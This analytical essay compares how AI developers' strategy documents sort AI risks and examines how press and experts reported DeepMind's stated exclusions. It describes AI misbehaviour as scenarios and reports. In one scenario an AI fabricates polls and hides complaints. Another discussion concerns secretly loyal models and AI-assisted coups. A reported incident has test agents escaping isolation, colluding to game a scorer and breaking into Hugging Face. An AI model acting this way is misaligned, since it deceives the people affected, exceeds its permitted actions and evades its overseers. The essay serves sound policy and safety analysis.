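| A grid-control agent burns out a line it did not know was faulty | Accident | "Innocent" mistake | Misaligned AI | Mistake (out of scope) |
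| A developer orders an obedient system to help it seize power | Misuse, in the ordinary sense of the word | Disruption of power structures, at most | Misuse | No area |
| People and institutions cede decisions to AI over years | Societal disruption | Disruption | Societal disruption | Structural risk (out of scope) |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Accident | Technical alignment problem | Misaligned AI | Misalignment |

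### The first three scenarios

The criminal's attack would count as misuse under every definition, but the definitions can differ on similar cases. Suppose an army attacks an enemy's power stations with a model that the developer supplied for that purpose. This isn't misuse under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, because the developer wanted the model used this way. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, it depends on whether the attack violates "laws and democratic values".

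The false answers resemble an example in the DeepMind paper, where a system confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. Anthropic lists dishonesty among the ways AI behaviour already diverges from what its creators intend. Altman's phrase "drastic accidents" fits poorly, because a lie is not really an accident and one false answer is rarely drastic.

Now suppose the developer trained the model to lie, perhaps to deny faults in the developer's products. The lies are no longer misalignment in DeepMind's sense. OpenAI calls an AI misaligned when it is out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent", but doesn't specify which of these prevails when they conflict. The lying model follows its instructions but violates most people's values, so one could argue either that it is misaligned under OpenAI's definition or that it isn't.

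OpenAI's 2025 page counts unintended bad consequences as misalignment. In the grid agent's case, that label might lead engineers to waste time looking for a fault in its training, when the fix is to give it the maintenance records. DeepMind's paper avoids this problem by putting mistakes in a separate category, although it then sets that category aside.

### When the developer intends the harm

If the leaders of an AI company order a system to help them take over a country, and the system does exactly what they want, the case fits none of DeepMind's four areas. It isn't misuse or misalignment, because nothing happens against the developer's intent, and it isn't a mistake or a structural risk, because the developer intends the harm. The alternative definition of structural risk at the front of the paper doesn't cover it either, since one person changing their mind might have prevented the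 coup.

Shah and colleagues write that their risk areas aren't exhaustive, so the omission isn't a contradiction, but it is odd because they describe much of the danger elsewhere in the paper. In their chapter on misuse, they warn that AI may concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it, since someone who can automate many actions depends less on other people's help. They also say their definition of misuse is similar to an earlier one by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which covers any organisation that deploys AI to undermine the security of others, with no exception for developers.

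Others have also defined misuse more widely. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes misuse in its usual sense as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, listed "power seeking" under misuse, along with cyber weapons and superhuman persuasion, in a talk titled *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. So the gap comes from the phrase "against the intent of the developer". It helps engineers decide which requests to block, but using it means assuming that their employer is trustworthy.

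The size of the gap depends on who counts as the developer. If a chief executive secretly breaks a company policy against political interference, one could classify this as misuse by a user, because the company didn't intend the harm. That argument no longer works if the board approves the plan, or if the executive has enough control to rewrite the policy first. The definition therefore offers little protection against people who want complete control, because it stops applying once they have complete control of the company.

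The paper also describes a close counterpart to the coup, in which an AI system helping to plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It fabricates polls that show public support, hides complaints and persuades the planners to adopt its plan, because it believes people would agree if they knew better. Shah and colleagues class this as misalignment. The case would fit none of their categories if the developer had ordered the fake polls, even though the residents would be no better off.

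*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how such a seizure of power might happen. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing their work. The report identifies three main dangers. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other organisations then rely on. A small group could have exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons development.

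DeepMind's definitions classify secret loyalties inconsistently, depending on who hides them. If one engineer makes a model secretly loyal to himself without the company's knowledge, the model is misaligned because it works against the company's intent. If the company hides the loyalty and sells the model to an army, the model does what the company intended, so it isn't misaligned. The second case is probably more dangerous, because the company has more resources than the engineer and nobody inside it is trying to catch the problem.

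DeepMind sorts risks by the remedies they need. This case needs different remedies, so by that rule it deserves its own area. The developer operates most of the paper's safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring, refusal training and user vetting, and can switch them off for itself. The paper's first defence against misalignment makes the system do what the developer wants, which is the problem here. One security measure, limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own, would help somewhat by making it harder for one executive to act alone. Davidson and his colleagues recommend measures that outsiders can check or share in, including rules that forbid AI systems from assisting coups, audits for secret loyalties, and access to powerful systems for several independent parties.

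*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls powerful AI that is aligned to malicious people the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system works for. Its two main remedies address bad principals other than the leading developer. Governments would keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters, and limits on open-sourcing the most powerful models would make their safeguards harder to remove. A company that already has the computing power and the model doesn't need to steal anything or remove someone else's safeguards.

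OpenAI's 2025 page deals with the coup better than DeepMind's paper does, at least in its definition of misuse, which makes no exception for developers and so covers OpenAI's own executives. A legal takeover, for instance through emergency powers granted by a parliament, raises the same doubt as legalised surveillance. The page's safeguards are weaker than its definition, because its principle of human control concerns whether people can supervise an AI system and shut it down, and a dictator with an obedient AI system can do both.

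Anthropic's 2023 essay comes closest to describing a company taking over its country when it warns that rapid progress would change "power structures both within and between nations". A takeover would be such a change, but the essay presents these changes as disruption caused by rapid AI progress, not as something a developer might do on purpose. In describing a world where alignment is easy, which is where an obedient system is most likely, the essay mentions shifts in *international* power but not a seizure of power at home. Amodei's 2026 essay is clearer on this point because it lists AI companies among those who might seize power.

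A company could reasonably leave the danger that it poses to courts, boards and governments to handle, rather than plan against itself, as long as it says so in its documents. DeepMind's paper leaves many things to governance, but it doesn't list this danger among them.

The coup also depends on the system actually obeying. In the discussion below *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rob Bensinger proposed that someone who tries to become dictator but fails to solve alignment belongs in the "accident" group, because their plans no longer matter once they can't carry them out. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought that a human coup attempt would also make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with a great deal of power and couldn't easily use other people to control it while it seized that power for them. If that is right, a developer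 that plans only for misalignment still has a reason to worry about coups.

### When people hand over decisions gradually

In the fifth scenario, no one plots to cause harm. It fits a category in every document, but only DeepMind's names it directly, as a gradual loss of control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that humanity could permanently lose influence over its future even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

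Kulveit and his co-authors start by arguing that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need people. Amodei made the second point about democracy and work. Kulveit and his co-authors also apply it to states, which need taxpayers and soldiers, and to culture, which needs people to make it and pass it on. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak, because a government that treats them too badly harms its own economy and army.

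AI could end the dependence. Competition would push companies to replace people, as Mowshowitz argued in his criticism of OpenAI's page, and it would put the same pressure on states. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies also has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. (States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent.)

Kulveit and his co-authors think these changes would reinforce one another. People who lose economic influence find it harder to get laws that protect them. AI-made culture could make the change seem normal, and companies that profit from AI could lobby to speed it up. Normally a society might use its politics to correct its economy, or its culture to correct its politics, but here all three would drift in the same direction.

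This is a difficulty for DeepMind's definition of structural risk, under which there is in principle plenty of time to counteract the cause. On Kulveit's account, the constraint is people's power to act rather than time. They have the most power early, when the harm is hardest to see, and by the time it is obvious they may no longer be able to respond through votes, strikes and purchases.

When the paper appeared on LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, commented that he was sceptical of this kind of failure if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. People could then rely on AI systems that represented their interests and were as capable as anyone else's. Such a system could warn an investor, for example, that an AI-run company was quietly weakening her rights as a shareholder. Greenblatt was more worried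 about some people using AI to take power from others, which he thought would call for rather different measures.

The critics' argument is much weaker if an aligned system is slower or less capable than a careless one, because competition will then reward people who use the careless one. Even if the aligned system has no such disadvantage, good advice doesn't solve a coordination problem. An honest adviser might correctly tell each of a million people that they can't change the outcome alone. Someone who owns no shares and can no longer find work may have little to bargain with, even with an excellent adviser.

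Greenblatt's objection therefore seems stronger against the claim that all of humanity loses control than against the claim that most people do. If a few owners keep control of their AI systems and no longer need everyone else, the result falls between the fourth and fifth scenarios. Its classification under DeepMind's definitions would then depend on what the owners intended, and they may have wanted only to get richer, not to harm anyone. Grace described this kind of case in 2020, suggesting that AI might give some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't own or care about. She found the categories of misuse, misalignment and accident less helpful for thinking about such scenarios.

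### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, and agents running in the tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They began looking for a general way to cheat the automated scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

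This is misalignment under DeepMind's definitions, because nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR's investigators warn that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. But the classification doesn't depend on the details they might have got wrong.

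The incident also has features of the other areas. The broken tasks were a human error, and the agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they reached their answers. These mistakes help explain the agents' behavior, but the attack wasn't a mistake in DeepMind's sense, because the agents knew they were going beyond their task.

It is harder to say whether the attack was partly structural. The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, and removing any one of them might well have changed little. For example, one agent set up the main message board, but others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Under the definition at the front of DeepMind's paper, a harm is structural if changing one system's alignment would not have prevented it. Whether the attack fits depends on whether "system" means an agent or a model. Hundreds of agents can run on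 the same model, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a single internal research model, so better training of that model might have prevented most of it. Under DeepMind's other definition, the attack isn't structural, because the agents intended it and it was over within days.

Developers measure a model's hacking ability to find out what a criminal could do with it. OpenAI's July test, which ran these models with reduced safeguards, also gave them an opportunity to do harm themselves. A developer that plans for misuse and misalignment separately could easily overlook that.

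### Whether to separate misuse from misalignment

Richard Ngo went further and suggested getting rid of the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, he noted that the other speakers disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are but agreed on at least those two.

He argues on technical grounds that the two problems need much of the same work. A developer can use much of the same infrastructure to monitor users for signs of misuse and AI systems for signs of misalignment. Finding a model that will suddenly abandon its good behaviour is similar to finding a backdoor that somebody planted in a model. One AI passing another a hidden message that makes it do something bad is much like a human jailbreaking it.

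Ngo also argues that the distinction leaves out what matters most for policy, which is who the actors are. He thinks military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, or would do so, although people usually treat these weapons as a misuse problem and imagine terrorists with an open-source model. The terrorist threat is a reason to restrict such models. But states can get AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so if they are the main danger, open models might be worth having because they help everyone else defend themselves. The threat from misalignment varies in a similar way. A rogue system on a server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one that runs throughout a major army.

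Ngo's alternative is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. It might be a terrorist group or a law-breaking company, and outsiders often won't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge. The fourth scenario fits this definition without any need to decide whose intent counts. Other scenarios fit less well, because nobody grabs power in the grid accident or in gradual disempowerment, and the agents at Hugging Face seem to have been pursuing a passing score more than power. Ngo's proposal could replace two of DeepMind's areas and close the gap between them, but it could not replace all four.

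David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, objects to a different pair of terms, "accident" and "misuse". In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable, when its developers should have known better and some probably did. He also objects that "misuse" implies malicious intent, since he believes almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

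Some readers thought he was reading too much into the words. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call Three Mile Island an accident even though the official commission assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted to keep the distinction for newcomers, who often assume, even after he has told them otherwise, that an AI catastrophe can only happen if somebody wants it. Bensinger worried that talk of recklessness would lead researchers to examine their own feelings, find nothing reckless, and stop thinking about the properties of the AI.

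Krueger replied that he mainly objected to dividing all risk into these two kinds. He also asked Bensinger whether someone intends an outcome only if they sought it, or also if they could predict it. The same question applies to DeepMind's definitions. Suppose a company releases a companion app knowing that it will make many lonely people lonelier. If intending means seeking, nobody intends the harm, and it can be structural. If predicting the harm is enough, the developer intends it, and the case falls into the same gap as the coup. Shah and colleagues explain at length what it means for an AI to know that it is causing harm, but their definitions leave open what it means for a person to intend harm.

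DeepMind's sorting rule is also its answer to Ngo, since misuse and misalignment call for different mitigations. Ngo is right that the mitigations overlap, and DeepMind's own plan uses monitoring, access limits and adversarial testing against both. But a developer counters misuse by training the model to refuse to help criminals, and it can't rely on those refusals when the model itself may be the source of the harm.

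Shah and colleagues think a developer can in principle detect misalignment by examining the model alone, at least for a particular input. Detecting misuse also requires knowing the context in which the model is used. A request to find weaknesses in a hospital's network may come from the hospital's own security staff or from an extortionist, and the model's internals may be identical in both cases.

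The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. Background checks on users would have been pointless because OpenAI was running the tests, while training the models not to cheat might have prevented the attack. Better isolation would have helped whether the attacker was a person or a machine. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists lessons for security separately from lessons for alignment. The security lessons include a warning that human attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents like these, and the alignment lessons include the tendency of models to game their rewards. The two lists call for fairly different work, as one would expect from DeepMind's division, but OpenAI needed both to understand the incident.

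The argument from mitigations is a better reply to Ngo's technical point than to his political one. "Misuse" covers both terrorists and states, and blocking dangerous requests may stop a terrorist but won't stop a state that has its own model. The argument is also only a partial reply to Krueger's objection. DeepMind avoids the dichotomy he objects to by using four areas, and it names structural risk as one of them. But if Krueger is right about where most of the danger lies, the paper leaves most of it out of scope. His estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and researchers who expect misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe with little contribution from competition would reject it.

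### What the documents share and where they part

All four documents reserve most of their detailed technical plans for harm that can be traced to a malicious person or a faulty machine. Each company puts the remaining harms in a broad category and leaves them largely to society. The documents usually present the developer as the one preventing harm. Altman's case for the profit cap comes closest to treating the developer as a possible cause, but his argument was about greed, and he offered no comparable safeguard against a company that wanted to rule.

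The documents differ on whose wishes or interests an AI system must violate before something has gone wrong. DeepMind uses the developer's wishes, OpenAI's 2025 page mixes several standards, and Anthropic's essay appeals to people's "best interests".

These standards give similar answers in most of the scenarios, because developers, the law and the public all object to harms such as a burnt-out power line. They would differ over a model that refused to help its developer seize power. Under Anthropic's standard, the refusal is a success. Under OpenAI's, the model is aligned with human values but not with its instructions. Under DeepMind's, the refusal isn't misalignment because it causes no harm, but the developer could still use the training methods in DeepMind's paper to make the next model obey.

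## Whether readers notice what is left out

Few people will compare these documents definition by definition. Most hear about them through a company's announcement, a news report or a newsletter, so they learn about a document's limits only if somebody passes them on. This matters most for the problems that a developer leaves to others. For example, a legislator who thinks Google DeepMind already has a plan for structural risks has less reason to make one.

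Someone who writes about a strategy document can treat a limit on its scope in four ways:

- They don't mention it.
- They report it, so that their own readers learn that the developer has no plan for the problem.
- They criticise it.
- They take the document to cover what it excludes.

A journalist who doesn't mention a limit on the document's scope may know about it but have no room for it, so the omission isn't evidence of a misunderstanding. Either way, the article's readers don't learn about the limit. Thinking that the document covers more than it does, however, is an error that other people may repeat.

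DeepMind's 2025 paper is the best test case because it states what it excludes. OpenAI's 2025 page never mentions extinction, so it states no limit on that subject that a journalist could report or miss.

### From "out of scope" to "a deeper focus"

Shah and colleagues state the limit most plainly in the extended abstract, a summary of several pages at the front of the paper. They set mistakes "out of scope of the paper" and write that structural risks "are out of scope of this paper". They conclude that their strategy "thus focuses on" misuse and misalignment. After the two exclusions, "focuses on" can only mean that the strategy covers only these two areas.

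A reader skimming for measures could still wrongly conclude that the paper covers every area, because it mentions something relevant to each one. It lists four ways to reduce mistakes right after excluding them, and right after excluding structural risks it adds that much of its technical work will be relevant to those too.

The paper also has a one-paragraph abstract, which repeats the word "focus" but omits the exclusions. The authors identify four areas and write, "Of these, we focus on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment." On its own, this could mean that they leave the other two out, give them less space, or deal with them in some non-technical way. A careful reader would probably suspect an exclusion, since the abstract goes on to describe measures only for misuse and misalignment. The paper's overview diagram sets the four areas side by side, each with a definition and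 a "key driver of risk", and marks none of them as excluded.

In the company's blog post, Dragan and colleagues write of "a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment", which implies a shallower focus on other risks, but the paper's strategy leaves those risks out. In the same sentence, they promise a "systematic and comprehensive approach". All four signatories co-wrote the paper, so they presumably knew its scope. The wording most likely comes from compressing 145 pages into a short, upbeat announcement.

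Someone who read the whole post but nothing else would know a fair amount about two of the areas, misuse and misalignment. The post summarises DeepMind's main defences against them, from guarding model weights to AI debate and monitoring. It also covers DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its outside research partners and its new course on AGI safety.

Someone who read only the post would learn little more than the names of accidents (the post's word for mistakes) and structural risks. The post mentions each once, in the sentence that lists the four areas, and gives no example, no measure and no reason for treating them differently from the other two. The reader also wouldn't learn that the paper defers some problems to later work.

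One passage of the post makes the scope look wider than it is. Under the heading of misuse, Dragan and colleagues warn that advanced AI might influence public beliefs and behaviour "in ways that could lead to unintended societal consequences". By the paper's definitions, unintended harm to society is more likely to be a structural risk than misuse. The post then immediately describes DeepMind's measures against misuse, so a reader could reasonably assume that those measures address this harm.

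The post calls a coordinated international approach to governance "critical", but it presents governance as one of several things DeepMind is helping with, alongside industry forums and safety testing. The paper describes governance as half of the work, and as the half that the paper doesn't cover.

Google (2025) also published a short notice on its general company blog the next day. The notice lists no risk areas or limits and directs readers to the DeepMind blog. A reader who starts with the notice and reads on from there will see the word "comprehensive" before the phrase "out of scope".

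AI safety researchers could learn about the exclusions more directly. The authors announced the paper on a forum for such researchers, in a post that mostly reproduced the extended abstract, including both exclusions and a passage on limitations. The company's blog post, written for the general public, was vaguer. Suiting a text to its audience is normal, but the people who would have to deal with structural risks are mostly legislators, regulators and voters, who are more likely to see the company's blog than a technical forum. One more sentence in the blog post would have been enough to tell them that the paper has no plan for accidents or structural risks.

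### What the press made of it

Journalists had very little time to read the paper. Axios covered it on 2 April 2025, the day it came out. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI development* (2025) followed on 3 April, and Nolan's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025) appeared in Fortune on 4 April. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* gave the most technical detail.

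In the table, a report counts as mentioning the limit only if its readers could learn from it that the paper has no plan for mistakes or structural risks. A report that says only that DeepMind concentrates on other risks doesn't count.

| Report | What it tells readers about scope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Google goes into each of the four categories and "offers ways to reduce the risks" | Takes the paper to cover what it excludes |
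| SiliconANGLE | A "comprehensive framework" with four areas, followed by what DeepMind does "to mitigate these threats" | Probably takes the paper to cover what it excludes |
| The Decoder | "The current focus is on the first two" areas, in a picture caption | Does not mention the exclusion |
| Nolan | Four categories, and a strategy "focused on misuse prevention" | Does not mention the exclusion |

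None of the four reported the exclusion or criticised it.

Axios is partly right, since the paper does list remedies for mistakes. Its larger error is to include "societal shifts and policy changes" among the ways Google offers to reduce risk. That error may well come from Axios's interview with Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and one of the paper's authors, who said that regulation needs to be part of society's response and that the technology "can and should be regulated".

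Axios also describes structural risks as harm from the interaction of AI agents "with no one system at fault". This is close to the wording in the paper's diagram, "multi-agent dynamics, where no single agent is at fault". But Shah and colleagues count people and organisations as agents too. Leaving them out makes structural risk sound like a software problem that one would expect an AI laboratory to fix.

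SiliconANGLE explained structural risks better, giving economic disruption and power imbalances as examples. Two paragraphs later, it wrote that "to mitigate these threats" DeepMind was working on oversight, training techniques and tools for estimating uncertainty. The reporter may have meant only misalignment, since the sentence comes just after a passage on it, which is why the table says "probably". Read literally, though, the sentence means that DeepMind also hopes this work will prevent economic disruption.

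A report's wording gives some idea of its source. SiliconANGLE attributes its account to the paper but uses the blog post's word, "accidents", and closely follows the post's account of training and oversight. ActuIA, a trade publication, describes the paper with the phrase "explore four main risk areas", which is nearly the post's own. These similarities are consistent with reporters having summarised the post and credited the paper, but don't prove it.

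The Decoder's article shows that a writer can open the paper and still not state its scope clearly. The article quotes the paper on why AI might surpass people and covers four possible obstacles to training larger models, including an estimate that 100 million high-end chips could be available by 2030. It had room for a sentence on scope but doesn't include one. The caption comes closest, but "current focus" suggests that DeepMind will address the other two areas next. The paper leaves approaches to structural risks to future work without saying who will do it or when.

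Nolan does report a different limit, quoting the passage that leaves society to judge which harms count as severe, but she doesn't mention the larger set of problems that DeepMind leaves aside. She also describes the strategy as focused on misuse prevention, which is odd because the paper devotes more than twice as many pages to misalignment.

Nolan also quotes Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He called the paper an "admirable effort" but said "much more is needed", and he warned of "social and political upheaval unmatched in human history". Much of that upheaval would fall under structural risk, so he could naturally have mentioned the exclusion here. But the reasons she quotes are that advanced AI is unpredictable and that nobody knows how to control it. He was objecting that DeepMind's plan isn't strong enough, not that it leaves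 out half of the risk areas.

### Readers who know the field

Even expert readers can miss what a paper leaves out. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and had answered forum readers' questions about what his own company's essay left out, so he was well placed to notice. Yet in *Import AI 407* he writes that DeepMind "tackles four main classes of risk" and describes the paper as an overview of each, with a detailed set of interventions "to deal with them". His examples of interventions are testing for dangerous capabilities, which he links to misuse, and transparency and oversight, which he links to misalignment. He gives no examples for the other two classes, only "etc".

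Clark had evidently looked beyond the blog post, because he summarises four of the paper's background assumptions. The extended abstract sets these out just before the passage with the exclusions. He may have missed that passage or thought it unimportant in a newsletter with several other items. What interested him was misalignment. He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a paper on the "car as an adversary", which admits that its cars might one day decide to run people over. He commends DeepMind for its honesty about this and wonders why such statements don't attract more attention. (A structural version of the comparison would have been about traffic jams and suburbs where nobody can live without a car.)

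Another specialist reader reported the scope accurately in a public note of passages and diagrams copied from the paper for later reference. The note records that structural risks and mistakes are out of scope and gives the authors' reason for each. It also records that the paper leaves aside longer-term research bets, such as theoretical work on the nature of agents, because the authors wanted measures that developers could apply quickly. The reader introduced the note as a collection of quotations, listed the exclusions among miscellaneous points that had caught their attention, and offered no opinion on any of it.

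A commenter under the authors' forum announcement had read much less of the paper, as they acknowledged, and relied on the extended abstract. They were happy with the content and praised DeepMind for a plan to address "misuse and misalignment risks" that it could put into practice quickly. That describes the scope correctly but doesn't mention that anything is missing. The commenter worried instead about whether DeepMind's leadership would agree to moderately costly safety measures, and later added that they thought the same about Anthropic.

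Much of the discussion below that announcement concerned whether the plan would work. One participant doubted that people could use debates between AI systems to supervise agents, arguing that the method assumes the systems are already aligned. A defender replied that the aim is to design a game in which honesty wins, so the debaters don't need to care about the truth. This is a serious technical argument about the first line of defence against misalignment, but it also illustrates how a detailed plan for two problems can draw readers' attention away from the other two.

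Samuel Albanie's short description of the paper in Filan's interview is more accurate than the blog post's. He called it a technical research agenda "for addressing some of the severe risks" that AGI might pose. From the words "technical" and "some of", a listener can tell that the paper leaves things out. Albanie also said that one purpose of publishing the approach was to invite criticism. People can criticize it better when they know which parts of the problem the authors meant to cover.

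### When a developer's employee reads more into a text than it contains

Some insiders also overestimate what a document covers. A forum post about an early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divided AI risks into misuse, accidents, structural risks and "agentic" risks, which come from systems that pursue their own goals. According to the post, Anthropic had designed the policy with only "misuse" and "autonomy and replication" in mind.

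An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the company had been thinking about all four. The employee described accidents and agentic risks as two ends of a spectrum of how robustly a system pursues its goals, and pointed to technical research along that spectrum. They conceded that the policy emphasized accidents less, because accidents depend more on how people use a particular system, and asked for suggestions on how to test for them in advance.

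On structural risks, the employee wrote that Anthropic couldn't solve them alone but wasn't neglecting them. The main evidence was that Anthropic left other companies' models out of the baseline when it judged how much danger its own model added. If a competitor had already released a model that was better at hacking, Anthropic would not use this as a reason to allow more hacking ability in its own. The employee also cited Anthropic's unilateral commitments, its work on industry practice and its testimony to governments, and was fairly confident that Anthropic's net effect on structural risks was positive.

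The post's author then explained that the claim was about the policy's text, which explicitly listed two categories of catastrophic risk, misuse and autonomy. The author hadn't meant that Anthropic's staff never thought about other catastrophic risks.

Both were right, since one was describing a document and the other a company. But the document is the safer guide for anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its word. The employee's best evidence is now weaker, because Anthropic's 2026 rewrite dropped the unilateral pledge to pause and let the company weigh its own risk against its competitors'. The narrower reading has held up better, at least for structural risk.

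Anthropic's "Core Views" drew a different kind of response, perhaps because it contains no explicit exclusions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Anthropic posted the essay, one reader asked why the company had deployed Claude publicly, since this seemed likely only to intensify an arms race. The reader thought Anthropic should say so if the purpose was to pay for safety research. Another reader recalled that Anthropic had begun Claude's limited public deployment about two months after its biggest funder, FTX, went bankrupt and about a month before Google invested. A third asked why Google, a for-profit company, would have invested $300 million.

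These readers had noticed a structural problem and an omission, but they treated both as a puzzle about Anthropic's motives and didn't ask why the essay proposes work on structural risks only if alignment turns out to be easy. The LessWrong readers who asked about policy and drafted a paragraph on avoiding races came much closer to asking this. People seem to notice gaps in a document mainly when they come to it with a question it doesn't answer.

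Some readers do criticize a developer's omissions outright, as Alexander, Mowshowitz and the MIRI author all did with OpenAI's statements. But all the readers here were hand-picked, and most of them write in public and in English. Their responses show that each of the four outcomes happens, but not how often. We can't conclude from four news reports, for example, that half of all journalists misread the paper.

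### What research exists

A limited search found no surveys or experiments on whether readers understand the scope of developers' strategy documents, though some may exist. The closest studies examine either the documents themselves or people's reactions to other texts about AI.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety frameworks against a list of criteria. One criterion is whether a company explains why it excludes a type of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on it. OpenAI has published its tests for including a risk but, according to the study, doesn't explain why the excluded risks fail them. Cohere explicitly rejects radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI, so readers can at least tell what its position is.

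Google DeepMind's framework must have scored 10% or less on this criterion, even though the company's researchers had published their reasons for excluding mistakes and structural risks in April of the same year. Those reasons are in the paper, but the study scored only the framework, so a reader who wants to know what DeepMind leaves out, and why, has to read the paper as well as the framework.

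The study's own list of what a framework should cover is also incomplete. It suggests four domains: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and automated AI research. Only DeepMind covered all four, but a framework could do so without mentioning unemployment, inequality or the concentration of power. People who check a document for gaps need a list to check it against, and this one resembles the lists that the companies drew up for themselves.

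The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks to an audience of governments. According to the report, most concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour, while a minority add risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. This description is accurate and useful, but officials can use it to identify the problems no company has taken on only if they already have a longer list to compare it with.

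Two experiments studied readers more directly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested whether AI experts react differently to different arguments for AI safety. Each expert received one of four short texts at random and then answered questions. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

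*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a larger sample from the general public. Its researchers kept 815 of the 900 responses they collected between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about their views before and after reading a packet of articles. Most packets described either a language model or a recommendation system, with or without human terms, and another packet was about doomsday.

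Neither experiment asked people what a company had promised to do, but researchers could easily adapt the method. They could give some people DeepMind's blog post and others the extended abstract, then ask whether the company has a plan for mass unemployment caused by AI. If, hypothetically, 50% of the blog post group and 30% of the extended abstract group said yes, a standard test with about 93 people in each group would detect the difference four times out of five. A third group could read the Axios article, which would help separate confusion caused by the company's wording from confusion added by the press.
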